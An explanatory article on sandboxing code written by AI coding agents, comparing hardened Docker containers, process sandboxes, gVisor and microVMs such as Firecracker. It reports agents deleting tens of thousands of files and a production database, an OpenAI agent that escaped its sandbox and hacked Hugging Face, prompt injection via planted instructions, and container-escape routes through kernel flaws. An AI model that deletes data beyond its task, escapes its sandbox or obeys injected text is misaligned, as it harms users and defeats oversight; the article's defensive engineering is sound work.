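# Sandboxing AI-generated code changes before production: containers, WebAssembly and their limits

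## From an AI's proposed change to running software

An AI coding agent is a program that uses a language model to work on a software project with little supervision. It reads files, edits them, runs commands and uses the output to choose its next step. The agent can hardly check a fix without running the program, so its new code runs before anyone has read it. The standard precaution is to run the code in a sandbox, an environment that limits what the code can read, change, contact or use up, so that bad code ideally damages only the sandbox.

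*A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (Ge, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes a style of work in which developers judge an agent's program by watching what it does, without reading it line by line, so a trial run is the only inspection the code gets.

A process is a running program. The kernel is the core of the operating system, and it controls hardware, files, memory and the network for every process. A process can do arithmetic in its own memory, but to open a file or a network connection it must make a request to the kernel, known as a system call. Many sandboxes restrict code by controlling these calls. A container is a group of processes with a restricted view of the machine, whose system calls go to the same kernel as those of other processes. A virtual machine is a software imitation of a whole computer with its own kernel, so code inside it makes system calls to that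 kernel instead of the kernel of the host, the real machine it runs on. A sandbox can also enforce limits in the runtime, the program that executes the code. WebAssembly, a portable instruction format, works this way. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), a paper on a sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers, sorts the available products in the same way, by whether they rely on a shared kernel, a separate kernel or a language runtime.

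### The path of one change

A hypothetical company runs a payment service that misreads dates. When a customer types 03/04/2026 to mean 3 April, the service reads it as 4 March and sends the money a month early. A developer asks an agent to fix the bug. The agent edits the date parser (the function that turns typed text into a date), adds an open-source package that handles regional date formats, and edits the build script (the commands that turn source code into a runnable program) to include the package's data in the finished service. Together these edits make up the change, which programmers also call a diff or a patch.

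According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, a cloud task for Codex, the company's coding agent, starts in a container with a copy of the repository (the project's files and their history). A setup script then installs the packages the project already uses. The script has internet access and can use secrets, such as a password for a private package store. Codex removes the secrets before the agent starts work, and by default it also cuts the internet connection.

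On a developer's laptop the starting position can be much worse. Coding agents there run command-line tools with the user's own permissions, according to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, which comes from the chipmaker's in-house attack team. Those permissions typically cover the developer's access keys and every other project on the disk. A vendor can narrow this: OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* gives the local defaults for Codex as no network access and no writing outside the project folder. Still, when Prasakis put the question to 68 users of coding agents in an informal survey, only 26 said that they currently used a sandbox. (Some of the rest may have been in one without knowing it, since Codex turns its own on by default.)

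Code that nobody has read first runs when the agent installs the new package. Package managers, the tools that download packages, commonly let a package run commands during installation, with the same access as the agent. In the Codex cloud, installation fails unless the project's owner has turned on internet access for the agent. If it fails, the package first runs later, either in automated testing or in the setup phase of a future task, before the secrets are removed.

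Next the agent runs the tests, which executes the edited parser and the build script. The package's code also runs again, before any test calls it, because importing a module executes its top-level code, the statements outside any function. The framework that *MuninAI* (2026) describes for independent research groups keeps its sandbox active from the first import for this reason. All of this code still runs with the agent's access.

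When the tests pass, the agent opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the main code, where people and automated checks can examine it. The automated checks are run by continuous integration (CI), in which a separate machine fetches the proposed code, builds it and tests it again. The altered build script now runs on that machine with the access that the project's owners gave to CI, which is often more than the agent had.

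On GitHub, the largest host of software projects, that access depends on where the change comes from. According to GitHub's *Compromised runners*, a pull request from a fork, an outsider's separate copy of the project, runs with read-only permissions and no secrets, while one from a branch inside the repository can expose the project's secrets and a temporary token that may allow writing to the repository. GitHub's own agent, Copilot, pushes to a branch inside the repository. While it works, it receives only the secrets that the owners have set aside for agents, not the CI secrets. The same build script may therefore have access on the CI machine that it lacked on the agent's machine. By default, GitHub holds the CI jobs until a person with write access approves them, though owners can let them run automatically.

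An attacker can exploit this without access to the CI settings. MITRE's *Poisoned Pipeline Execution* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, lists makefiles, scripts, unit tests and linters (style checkers) as places to hide harmful code until CI runs it. MITRE advises keeping unreviewed code out of CI where possible, and otherwise running it on isolated machines without secrets.

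A person then merges the change, with or without reviewing it. In *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, Soualhi and Suleiman (2026) studied 26,999 merged pull requests from June and July 2025, most of them by agents. Only about 4.5% of the agents' pull requests changed both application code and build or deployment files, as the date fix does if its build script is a shell script in the project's scripts folder. Of the agents' pull requests that changed both, 43% to 56%, depending on the dataset, were merged without outside review.

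After the merge, colleagues fetch the code and build it on their own laptops, with their own access. The release system builds it with the credentials for publishing software. The payment service then runs it for customers, which gives the parser and the package the service's access to the customer database and the keys for moving money. The reviewer, if there was one, has read the parser and the build script, but the package most likely appeared in the diff only as a name and a version number.

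### Why such code counts as untrusted

Code is untrusted when nobody yet has grounds to vouch for it, even if nobody suspects it of being harmful. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) applies the term to shell commands that language models generate, third-party scripts that an agent fetches as it runs, and plugins of unknown origin. Harm can come from the agent's own mistakes, from instructions that someone has planted in what it reads, or from a package that was already malicious when the agent found it.

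An AI agent can cause damage by mistake, without anyone intending harm. In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project (TechRadar, *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*). The agent was rebuilding a test environment that contained links to folders elsewhere. It mistook the links for real folders and followed them into the working files, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. The account rests on a Reddit post that its writer has since deleted, but it is not an isolated case. Among the 207 reports of damaged, deleted or leaked files in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 42% involved harm outside the project the agent was working on. Where the reports showed whether the user could recover, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent.

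Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt such incidents to test their causes. In one, from July 2025, a coding agent made by the firm Replit deleted the production database (the live one, with real data) of the company SaaStr. The researchers built two offline copies of the setup, which differed only in whether the project's tests used the production database or a temporary one. Current models wiped the production rows in about half of the sessions where the tests used the production database, and in none of the 15 where they used the temporary one. Across all the rebuilt incidents, five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% after the researchers removed the hazard. The payment company's agent could likewise empty the table of payments just by running the tests, as it should.

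In a prompt injection attack, an AI follows instructions hidden in material it reads. A few lines in the date package's documentation or a comment on the bug report would be enough. NVIDIA's team calls this the primary threat to coding agents. But of the 72 incidents with real-world harm that Wang, Alam and colleagues examined, 62 involved no attacker. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) draws on 547 confirmed failures from GitHub's issue trackers and likewise traces the most consequential ones to ordinary tasks.

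These counts cannot establish which danger is greater, because neither collection gives a rate per task and successful attacks that go unnoticed are not reported. They do show that a filter for injected instructions cannot replace a sandbox, because most of the harm that Wang, Alam and colleagues counted involved no injected instructions.

A malicious package can do harm without misleading the agent at any later step. MITRE records that APT38, a North Korean hacking group, planted fake dependencies in packages on npm, the main JavaScript registry, and that the hostile code ran on developers' machines or in CI during installation or update. Agents also sometimes make up package names, and an attacker can publish malware under those names. Prasakis lists this risk among the reasons for sandboxing.

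Why an agent turned hostile hardly matters to the design of a sandbox. Prasakis treats the agent as the adversary, with full control of everything inside the sandbox, whatever the reason for its hostility.

### Testing a change, and confining it for good

In the date example, the sandbox is a temporary workspace where the agent builds and tests its change. The change leaves as a diff, and the rest can be deleted. Such a sandbox needs the tools for building software, including compilers, package managers and often some network access. Its protection ends when the change leaves, so the merged parser runs in the payment service without isolation unless the company adds some.

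Sometimes a company has to run code that nobody has reviewed. Suppose the payment service also lets shopkeepers ask for a custom report in plain words, and a model writes a small program to answer each request. Nobody will ever review those programs, so they will always run in the sandbox. It has to start almost at once, contain the program every time, and give each program only the figures of the shopkeeper who asked for the report. Cloud providers already do something close to this with code that their customers upload. Prasakis notes that Amazon runs its Lambda service in microVMs, which are small virtual machines with their own kernel and few emulated devices.

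The date parser would suit a sandbox fairly well because it needs only a piece of text to read. If the sandbox only passed in the text and took back a date, the parser could not touch the customer database, whatever its package contained. It could still return the wrong date, 4 March, and neither kind of sandbox would catch that by itself. *MuninAI* states that executing code verifies that it runs without error, not that its result is correct.

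### What a sandbox protects

Prasakis draws two boundaries around the agent. The south boundary faces the host and protects it from what happens inside the sandbox, such as malware or file deletion. The north boundary faces the network. It keeps data in the sandbox from leaving and keeps the agent from attacking anyone else. A sandbox can secure one boundary and leave the other open. For example, a virtual machine with a flawless kernel and an open internet connection protects the developer's laptop but lets the agent send the payment company's source code anywhere. As an example of harm to outsiders, Prasakis cites an OpenAI agent that exploited a chain of vulnerabilities to get out of its sandbox and onto the internet, then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

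*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026), a paper on another sandbox for agents, starts from an agent's need for a network, credentials, and a way to hand back its work, each of which can also be used to do harm. The work itself complicates the two-boundary picture because it has to cross to the host to be useful, and it may include CI instructions that run on the next push.

People who build and secure these systems disagree about where to focus their effort. Some consider a hardened container that lasts for a single task enough, and OpenAI runs Codex's cloud tasks in containers. Ghosh and Prasakis want a separate kernel for each sandbox, because containers on one machine share a kernel and a flaw in it exposes them all. Advocates of WebAssembly want code to start with no access until someone grants it. Others put the network and credentials first, because data leaves through the network and credentials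 are what a thief most wants. NVIDIA's team is close to this view. It requires limits on network access and on where the agent may write, but only recommends a separate kernel. Still others regard human review as the decisive check, as in GitHub's rule that a person must review and merge whatever its agent proposes.

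## The case for a hardened container discarded after each task

Tools such as Docker build a Linux container by combining several kernel features, each of which limits what an ordinary process can do. Engineers who consider a container enough for testing an agent's change want it hardened, meaning that nearly all of these features are switched on, and deleted when the task ends. Docker's default settings provide only part of this hardening.

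### Building the container

A container starts from an image, a read-only set of files that includes the programs a project needs, such as its compiler. Docker places an empty writable layer over the image. If the build script in the date fix replaces the compiler with a doctored copy, the copy goes into the writable layer and the image stays intact. Removing the container removes this layer, according to Docker's *Running containers*. However, a developer can use a bind mount to make a host folder available inside the container. By default, code in the container can write to that folder, and the changes appear on the host at once.

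A namespace makes a machine-wide resource look like a private copy to the processes inside it. The Linux manual page *namespaces(7)* lists eight types. The mount namespace determines which files a process can find. No path inside the container leads to the developer's access keys, so the new date package cannot read them. The process ID namespace hides the developer's other programs, so the package cannot inspect or stop them. The network namespace gives the container its own network connections, but Docker leaves these open to the internet by default, so the package could use them to send the payment company's source code elsewhere.

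Some resources have no namespace. Linux has one for the clocks that count time since the machine started, but none for the date. If a test of the date parser could set the date to 3 April, it would change the date for every program on the host. Docker therefore uses capabilities and seccomp, both described below, to prevent containers from setting the clock.

Control groups, or cgroups, limit how much memory, processor time and disk traffic the container can use. They stop one container from bringing down the machine but, as Docker points out, do nothing to protect data. Docker sets no memory limit by default, so a faulty parser that builds an endless list could use up the host's memory, and the kernel might have to kill the host's own programs. With a limit in place, the kernel kills a process in the container instead. Qoder, a platform for AI agents, gives each container 4 virtual processor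 cores, 8 GB of memory and 25 GB of disk, and limits each turn of the agent's work to 30 minutes.

Docker runs processes in a container as root, the Linux administrator account, unless the user or the image specifies another account. Linux divides root's power into separate capabilities, and Docker grants 14 of the 41 in its documentation by default. Root in a container cannot load code into the kernel or set the clock, but it can still ignore file permissions and craft raw network packets, neither of which is needed to parse dates. Docker advises removing every capability that the process does not need, which for the date fix probably means all 14.

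Seccomp is a kernel feature that filters system calls. Docker's default filter blocks around 44 of more than 300. The filter partly overlaps with capabilities but acts earlier. If a capability is missing, the kernel refuses a request after it has started to process it, whereas seccomp blocks the request before the code that handles it runs, so the request cannot trigger any flaw in that code. The date package can still open files and start programs, but it cannot use the kernel's key store, which has no namespace either. The filter is easy to lose when moving to another system. Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines, applies no filter unless its operator chooses one, according to its version 1.34 documentation.

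Mandatory access control adds rules, set by the machine's administrator, that even root must obey. The two common systems, AppArmor and SELinux, both have ready-made rules for Docker. If a mistake in the settings exposed a host folder to the date package, such a rule could still deny access. Docker calls these rules an extra safety net and says they overlap greatly with capabilities.

The last step is to limit the privileges code would have if it escaped the container. Docker's *Isolate containers with a user namespace* explains how to map root inside the container to an unprivileged account on the host, so that a date package that escaped would have no special privileges there. Docker leaves this mapping off by default. In Docker's *Rootless mode*, the background service that manages the containers also runs without root. When it runs as root, anyone who can send it commands can start a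 container with the host's whole disk mounted inside. An agent with permission to run Docker commands on a normal installation therefore has the power of root on that machine.

A developer could build and test the date fix with these settings:

```bash
options=(
  # Delete the container when the command ends
  --rm
  # The only host folder in the container: a copy of the project
  --mount type=bind,source=/tmp/date-fix,target=/work
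  --workdir /work
  # No network connections
  --network none
  # Limits on memory, processor time and number of processes
  --memory 4g --cpus 2 --pids-limit 256
  # None of root's capabilities, and no way to regain them
  --cap-drop ALL
  --security-opt no-new-privileges
  # An ordinary user instead of root
  --user 1000:1000
)
docker run "${options[@]}" build-tools ./build-and-test.sh
```

Docker applies its seccomp filter by default, while user mapping is set in the configuration of Docker's background service. Because the network is off, the packages must already be in the image or in the copy of the project. Podluck, a guide to container settings, recommends the two lines about capabilities for every container. It also recommends making the container's own files read-only, which is stricter but requires a separate place for a build's temporary files.

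### What deletion removes, and what it leaves

When the task ends, the container's processes stop and Docker deletes the writable layer. The kernel then removes the namespaces, unless something else on the machine still holds them open. If the date package had left a program running in the background to watch for secrets, or had altered the compiler to insert a back door into everything it built, neither the program nor the altered compiler would be there when the next task began. GitHub's *Application card* defines Copilot's temporary environment as one that GitHub destroys after the session so that no state persists between runs.

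This matters more for an agent than for ordinary software, because an agent can also carry bad instructions from one task to the next. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* warns that an instruction planted in an agent's memory files or in a mounted workspace takes effect again each time the agent starts. A new container with a clean copy of the project won't contain that instruction unless it is already in the repository.

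Deleting the container cannot retrieve data the code has already sent out. It also doesn't remove the code change, which must be kept to be useful and runs again in CI. In the configuration above, everything the build writes to the mounted copy also remains, so the developer has to delete that folder separately.

Caches are easier to overlook. A new container has none of the project's packages, so a strictly disposable design would reinstall them for each task. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *How to properly utilize Codex VM cache*, a developer reported that one application's full setup often took 13 minutes or longer, and that tasks that changed a few lines took 15 minutes. Providers therefore save a prepared environment and start later tasks from it.

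### How Codex and Copilot do it

OpenAI's system prepares the cache for a Codex cloud task by copying the repository, checking out the default branch (the main version of the code) and running the setup script. It keeps the resulting container state for up to 12 hours. A new task resumes from this state, switches to the branch it will work on, and runs an optional maintenance script to update the packages. The agent starts only after these steps. When it finishes, Codex shows the diff, and the developer can ask for further edits or open a pull request.

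According to OpenAI, Codex saves the state before the agent begins, so a hostile command in one session should not reach the next through the cache. A hostile package still can if the payment company merges the date fix and its setup script installs the project's packages. The script will install the new package the next time Codex rebuilds the cache, when the internet connection is on and the secrets are present. Whatever the package writes to disk becomes part of the saved state. In Business and Enterprise workspaces, all users with access to an environment share its cache, so one bad installation could reach a whole team's tasks for up to 12 hours, even though each task has its own container, and the next rebuild would install the package again.

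A setup script can also accidentally leave a password in the cache, for example by writing it to a settings file. Ellipsis, a company that runs coding agents in the cloud, shows how to avoid this by putting only the packages in a reusable image. The login to the secrets store is repeated in each session, so the token never enters the image. Claude Code's cloud sessions also support setup scripts and caching, according to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, so the same care applies there.

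GitHub runs its Copilot agent on GitHub Actions, its CI service. According to GitHub's *Organization runner controls for Copilot cloud agent* (2026), each task starts a new environment, by default on a standard runner (a machine that executes CI jobs). A project can list setup steps that install its packages before Copilot begins. Copilot could find the packages itself by trial and error, but GitHub's *About customizing Copilot cloud agent's development environment* calls that slow and unreliable. If a setup step fails, Copilot skips the remaining steps and starts work in the environment as it is.

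GitHub states that, with one exception, every runner it hosts is a new virtual machine, so Copilot's commands run on a kernel that serves only one task. The exception is the single-core runner, which is a container on a shared virtual machine. Copilot is good evidence that a large provider can discard the whole environment after each task, but it provides little evidence on whether a shared kernel is safe enough.

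Even a new machine can start with old files, since GitHub's sample setup file caches downloaded packages for reuse. The problem is bigger for companies that run Copilot on their own machines, and GitHub advises them to use each runner for only one job. Since April 2026, an organisation's administrators have been able to set the runner for all their projects and stop individual projects from choosing another. According to GitHub, outside the runner Copilot can reach only the repository it is working on and can push to only one branch, so a hijacked agent could not use Copilot's own access to overwrite the main code.

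### Lighter sandboxes on developers' machines

On a laptop, a developer often wants the agent to use the tools and files already there. A process sandbox restricts the agent's commands without giving them a separate image. On Linux, Codex and Claude Code both use bubblewrap, a small program that starts a command inside new namespaces, and Codex adds a seccomp filter. On macOS, both use Seatbelt, which is built into the system and checks a process's actions against a list of rules. Landlock, another Linux feature, lets a process give up access to files for itself and every process it starts. Codex still accepts "landlock" as another name for the command that tests its Linux sandbox, although bubblewrap is now the default.

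Anthropic notes that every process a command starts inherits the same limits, so the date package could not escape them by launching another program. Codex also makes parts of the project folder read-only. The agent can edit the parser, but not the `.git` folder, which contains the project's history and Git's settings, or the folder with Codex's own configuration.

Anthropic introduced its sandbox because frequent permission requests were wearing users out. Claude Code originally asked for permission before each write, shell command or network connection. Users approved roughly 93% of the requests, and the more they saw, the less attention they paid. Commands that stay within the sandbox's limits need no approval, which cut the number of requests by 84%. That figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox prevents, but users who see fewer requests are more likely to read them.

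In the design that Anthropic describes, commands may read files outside the project, including a developer's access keys, unless the developer blocks them. Without that block, only the closed network keeps the keys on the laptop. A part of Claude Code that runs outside the sandbox also determines whether to enforce the limits on each command. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected instruction or a tired user's click can get a command to run without those limits. In *A better way to limit Claude Code (and other coding agents!) access*, McCanna recommends that users set up bubblewrap around the agent themselves so that they don't have to trust a vendor's implementation, and considers this simpler than Docker.

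Support on Windows is more limited. Anthropic says Claude Code's sandbox works there only inside WSL2, Microsoft's environment for running Linux. OpenAI's *Sandboxing* describes an experimental Windows version for Codex that cannot prevent changes in folders every user can write to.

A process sandbox is also not disposable. The agent works on the real project folder, so a file it deletes is gone unless the developer has another copy. Putting the agent in a container solves this only if the project in the container is a copy. The process sandbox may also not work inside the container, because Bubblewrap has to create namespaces and the container's settings may forbid that. In that case, OpenAI suggests turning off Codex's own sandbox and relying on the container. It warns that a malicious project could then steal anything in the container, including the Codex credentials, and advises doing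 this only with trusted repositories.

### Why a container may be enough

A container runs ordinary Linux programs on an ordinary Linux kernel, so the payment company's compiler, package manager and test database work in it without modification. The standard image for Codex already contains common languages and tools. Docker chose its seccomp filter to keep such programs working and describes it as "moderately protective while providing wide application compatibility". The main exception is a project whose tests start containers themselves, because Docker does not run inside a Docker container by default. Docker's "privileged" setting makes that possible, but it gives the code nearly the same access to the host as a process outside any container.

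Containers also start faster and use less memory than virtual machines, because they don't run a second operating system. Anthropic's comparison of its own products lists the overhead as container start-up for one and a full boot for another, which uses a virtual machine, but it gives no timings. This advantage probably matters less for coding tasks. When installing packages takes 13 minutes, a few seconds hardly matter, and GitHub already runs a virtual machine for each Copilot task. Start-up time matters more for something like the shopkeepers' reports, where a customer is waiting for a program that may run for less than a second.

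A better argument for the disposable container is that an attacker would find little in it. Unlike a developer's laptop, the container for the date fix holds only a copy of one repository and some public packages. If the secrets are gone and the network is off by the time the agent starts, a hostile package that takes over the entire container gets source code that it cannot send anywhere. OpenAI's advice on hosting agents similarly recommends a separate environment for each user or workload, because agents that share one can reach the same files and credentials.

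When Claude runs code in Anthropic's chat service, it uses a container that lasts for one session, and Anthropic describes the damage a failure could do as minimal. The drawback is that Claude has no lasting workspace there and no access to the user's own files. The containers also use gVisor, which handles most system calls itself so that few reach the host's kernel. The example is therefore stronger evidence for short-lived, empty containers than for sharing a kernel.

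The kernel features behind containers are also old and widely used in production. Docker dates the namespace code to 2008 or earlier and the start of work on cgroups to 2006. Anthropic found that seccomp, gVisor and the software behind its virtual machines had been dependable, while its own custom network proxy failed. A team is likely to do better by building its sandbox from standard parts than by inventing its own.

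All of this assumes that the shared kernel is secure, and O'Reilly's *Docker security* warns that a flaw in it could let a process take over the host. Docker blocks some system calls because of such flaws. One caused an old container breakout. Three others belong to io_uring, a fast interface for reading and writing data, whose vulnerabilities attackers can use to escape. Docker recently also blocked a type of connection to the kernel's cryptographic functions because code in a container could use a 2026 flaw, CVE-2026-31431, to raise its privileges. Docker could block these only because somebody had found the flaws. Its filter leaves more than 250 calls open because ordinary programs may need them, and it doesn't protect against undiscovered flaws in those calls.

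The damage from an escape depends on what else is on the host. If the machine runs only the date fix and stores no credentials, the package can reach little of value by escaping. If the machine also runs other customers' tasks, their code is exposed. Deleting the container does not help once code has reached the host, because that code can keep running.

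## The case for giving untrusted code its own kernel

Containers share a kernel, so a flaw in it can expose the host and every container on it. A filter can block only some of the system calls that might reach such a flaw. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes how Amazon's engineers dealt with this problem. It cites a count of 224 different system calls for a typical installation of Ubuntu, a common version of Linux, and concludes that relying on filtering means trading security against compatibility.

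Giving the untrusted code its own kernel avoids that trade-off. The code can use every feature of its kernel, and the designers assume that the code will take over that kernel. Safety then depends on the much narrower interface between that kernel and the host. Amazon's software for this, Firecracker, has about 50,000 lines of code and relies on another 120,000 or so in the host's kernel. Agache and colleagues cite research that found only 3% of kernel bugs in frequently used code. They say this is mostly the same code that such software uses on the host.

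### Opening one file

Suppose the date package in the payment company's fix opens its file of regional formats. In an ordinary container, the host's kernel follows the path, checks the permissions and runs its filesystem code. The package could exploit a flaw anywhere in that kernel code.

In gVisor, a sandbox that began at Google, a component called the Sentry intercepts the request. The Sentry is a user-space kernel, an ordinary program that acts as the kernel for the code in the sandbox. Its developers rewrote Linux's system calls, memory management, filesystems and networking from scratch in Go, a language that prevents most memory errors. The Sentry can handle some requests without the host. For example, if the package looks up its own process number, the Sentry reads the number from a table it keeps.

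Opening a file on the host takes more work. The Sentry used to send each such request to the Gofer, a helper process outside the sandbox, which opened the file. The developers changed this default in 2023, as gVisor (2023) explains. The Gofer now gives the Sentry a handle to each folder that the container may use, and the Sentry opens files through those handles. The Sentry cannot reach a parent folder or follow a link out of the container's files. Looking up a file's details became more than twice as fast, and a set of realistic workloads took 12% less time. But the design now depends less on system call filters and more on Linux's filesystem isolation.

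An attacker who takes over the Sentry still has to get past the host's kernel, using only the few system calls the Sentry is allowed to make. The two kernels share no code, so a bug in one is unlikely to exist in the other.

Firecracker is a virtual machine monitor, the program on the host that creates a virtual machine and imitates its hardware. The package's request goes to the guest kernel, a real Linux kernel inside the virtual machine. The guest kernel follows the path and checks the permissions, so the host's kernel never handles either. The processor's virtualization features confine the guest kernel to the virtual machine's own memory. If the file's contents are already in that memory, the host does nothing. Otherwise, the guest kernel requests numbered blocks from its virtual disk, and Firecracker reads them from one large file on the host.

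Amazon's engineers gave Firecracker a virtual disk instead of a shared folder because filesystems are large and complex. Apart from the disk, Firecracker emulates a network card, a serial port and part of a keyboard controller. QEMU, the general-purpose alternative, emulates more than 40 devices and has over 1.4 million lines of code.

If the package took over the guest kernel and then exploited a bug in Firecracker's disk code, it would be running inside the Firecracker process on the host. Before the virtual machine starts, a wrapper called the jailer confines that process with the same features that make up a container. The process gets its own namespaces, no special privileges and a nearly empty folder. Its filter permits 24 system calls, while Docker's permits more than 250. The attacker would therefore need another flaw, in the host's kernel. However, a flaw in KVM, the part of the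 host's Linux kernel that runs virtual machines, could bypass the jailer. Firecracker has also had flaws, some of them in 2026.

Kata Containers applies the same idea to existing container tools. Kubernetes groups related containers into a pod, and Kata starts a light virtual machine for each pod. According to *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026), the operator can choose QEMU, Firecracker or a similar program called Cloud Hypervisor to run the virtual machine. The container's files start out on the host, so Kata must make them visible to the guest kernel. If Kata presents them as a virtual disk, the date package's request takes much the same path as in Firecracker. If it uses a shared folder, the guest kernel forwards the request to a process on the host, which opens the real file. A shared folder is more convenient, but it exposes the filesystem code that Amazon's engineers wanted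 to keep out of reach.

A virtual machine is not obviously safer than gVisor. gVisor's *Security Model* points out that the code that imitates a device can be more complicated than a system call, and that a virtual machine is only as safe as what the host exposes to it. Prasakis likewise warns that security depends on the implementation as well as the architecture. Neither gVisor nor a virtual machine stops side-channel attacks, in which code infers another program's data from effects such as the timing of a shared processor, so operators have to deal with these attacks on the host. Amazon, for instance, turns off hyperthreading, the feature that lets two programs share one processor core.

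### Start-up, memory and speed

Agache and colleagues report that Firecracker starts a virtual machine in under 125 milliseconds (ms) and adds about 3 MB of memory per machine, compared with 131 MB for QEMU. The startup time in these widely quoted figures covers only the period until the guest kernel starts its first process, on a machine with no network card and a kernel stripped of nearly all drivers. Using Ubuntu's standard kernel added 900 ms.

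Later measurements cover more of the startup process. *Nanvix* (2026) reports the time from a request to the first reply from a tiny web server, including setup of the sandbox and its network. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025) reports how long a complete container takes to start. Both papers promote rival systems, so their authors had some reason to show the established ones at their slowest.

| | First reply (*Nanvix*) | Later replies (*Nanvix*) | Complete start (*Goldilocks Isolation*) |
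|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | 3.3 ms | 0.12 ms | – |
| Docker container | – | – | 0.57 s |
| gVisor | 161 ms | 0.39 ms | 0.68 s |
| Kata Containers | – | – | 1.9 s |
| Firecracker | 1,055 ms | 0.24 ms | 2.4 s |
| Firecracker, from a snapshot | 69 ms | – | – |

gVisor starts almost as fast as an ordinary container, although the slowest 1% of its starts in *Nanvix* took about 1.2 seconds. A virtual machine adds one or two seconds, which matters mainly for short jobs such as the shopkeepers' reports. Wang and Zheng, whose own sandbox keeps the shared kernel, object that containers and microVMs can be excessive for Python code that runs for 50 ms.

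Providers can avoid most of the wait by starting machines before anyone needs them. The number of spares they need is the rate of new requests multiplied by the time each machine takes to start. At eight requests a second, a provider would need one spare if machines start in 125 ms, but about 19 if they take the 2.4 seconds in the table. Each spare uses memory while idle.

Another option is a snapshot, a saved copy of a running machine's memory that a new machine can resume from. The snapshot in the table holds an operating system that has already booted. *Readie* (2026) describes a sandbox that also saves the memory state of the setup that agents' code commonly needs. With the same amount of storage, this design prepared sandboxes 6.3 times faster than a single large image did.

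Memory use is harder to reduce. The 3 MB covers only Firecracker's own process, not the guest kernel or the memory the agent has used. Wu, Liao and Gu (2026) point out in *Tide* that an agent's virtual machine is nearly idle while it waits for the language model, yet the host still reserves the memory from its last burst of work. In their design, the virtual machine signals when a tool has finished or a wait has begun, so the host can reclaim memory. On six tasks with three coding agents, this cut memory use by 34% to 45% and added 1% to 5% to the running time. Part of the saving comes from moving a waiting agent's memory to disk. Amazon's engineers recommend turning that feature off on shared machines as a precaution against side channels, so a provider that follows their advice can't get the full saving.

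How much running code slows down depends on what it does. gVisor's *Performance Guide* reports no slowdown for pure computation, because the processor executes the instructions directly. System calls are slower. The tiny web server in the table, which does little besides make system calls, took about three times as long to reply under gVisor as it did as an ordinary process, and twice as long under Firecracker.

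*Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a deployment of agents in healthcare, reports that gVisor adds 20% to 40% overhead on sequential file reads and 2 to 5 ms to each new network connection. The paper describes this overhead as acceptable because the agents wait 500 to 3,000 ms for each response from the model. That reasoning applies less well to a build, in which the compiler and package manager may open thousands of files without waiting for a model.

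A separate kernel can also make performance steadier. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) reports an experiment in which one program repeatedly requested memory while up to seven neighbours did the same. In an ordinary container, the program slowed down as neighbours joined because they all competed for the same locks in the host's kernel. In Firecracker, it was slow just after start-up, while the host supplied its memory, but after that the neighbours did not affect its speed.

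### Agents that need Docker

Even Docker, whose business is containers, chose microVMs for coding agents. The main reason, according to Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026), is that agents often need Docker themselves, because many projects build container images or run their database in a container during tests. An ordinary container can provide Docker only by giving up most of its isolation. Docker Sandboxes instead gives each agent a microVM with a private Docker service. If the payment company's tests start a database container, that container runs in the agent's microVM.

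Docker wrote its own virtual machine monitor for the product because Firecracker runs only on Linux and many developers use macOS or Windows. In its announcement, Docker promises fast starts without giving timings and concludes that "there is no tradeoff". But *Architecture*, part of the product's documentation, states that sandboxes have a higher resource overhead because each needs its own virtual machine and Docker service.

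The documentation also qualifies the announcement's promise that the agent has "no path back to the host". By default, the sandbox mounts the developer's current folder, and the agent's edits appear on the host at once. A "clone mode" instead gives the agent a private copy and mounts the original read-only. Supported agents also share one folder of skills (reusable instructions for agents) across sandboxes, and can write to it unless the user opts out. A hijacked agent could plant an instruction there that reaches agents in other sandboxes, however strong the virtual machine is. Each sandbox also keeps its packages and files until someone removes it.

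Compatibility also matters to operators who run many sandboxes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the Beam team first used only gVisor to isolate its model training and evaluation tasks. As the tasks grew more complex, and some came to need several containers at once, more of them ran into missing Linux features and subtle bugs, so the team moved those tasks to Kata. Because gVisor rewrites Linux from scratch, programs can use only the features its developers have rebuilt, and those features may not behave exactly as they do in Linux.

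### Kubernetes and a plain virtual machine

A company that already uses Kubernetes can choose between gVisor and Kata with one line in a pod's settings. The Agent Sandbox project, run by one of Kubernetes' special interest groups, builds on this. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Podala Narasimha (2026) explains that an administrator writes a template for a sandbox, and the project's software can keep a pool of sandboxes started in advance. When an agent needs to run code, it claims one. His sample configuration uses gVisor, withholds the credentials for controlling Kubernetes, and keeps most of the restrictions that engineers recommend for a hardened container. He also advises giving each session a new sandbox. The paper reports no measurements of speed or of attacks stopped, so it is evidence only of how engineers can assemble such a system.

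*Coding Agents in KVM* (Nagashima, 2026) describes a simpler option for small research groups. Nagashima's open-source tool, KVM-Agent, uses QEMU to set up a full Ubuntu virtual machine. The agent has passwordless administrator access, so it can install a compiler or repair a broken system without asking anyone. The user controls the machine from the host and can delete and rebuild it. Nagashima recommends at least one machine per project, so that a hijacked agent finds only that project's code and credentials.

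He accepts that everything inside the machine may be lost or stolen. Internet access is on by default, and although a firewall inside the machine blocks local devices, an agent with administrator rights can switch it off. The machine also shares the host's clipboard to let users paste login addresses, so a password copied on the host could reach the agent. The separate kernel does not protect the host from any of this, because it all passes through channels the user has chosen to leave open.

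### Cloud servers, graphics processors and shared files

Most cloud servers are virtual machines, so running Firecracker or Kata on one requires nested virtualization (a virtual machine inside another), which the provider has to support and which tends to be slower. A company can instead rent a whole physical server, as Amazon's engineers do for Lambda. gVisor avoids the problem because its default mode needs no virtualization hardware. A company that runs one task per cloud server may not need any of these, because the task already has its own kernel, as GitHub's Copilot agent does.

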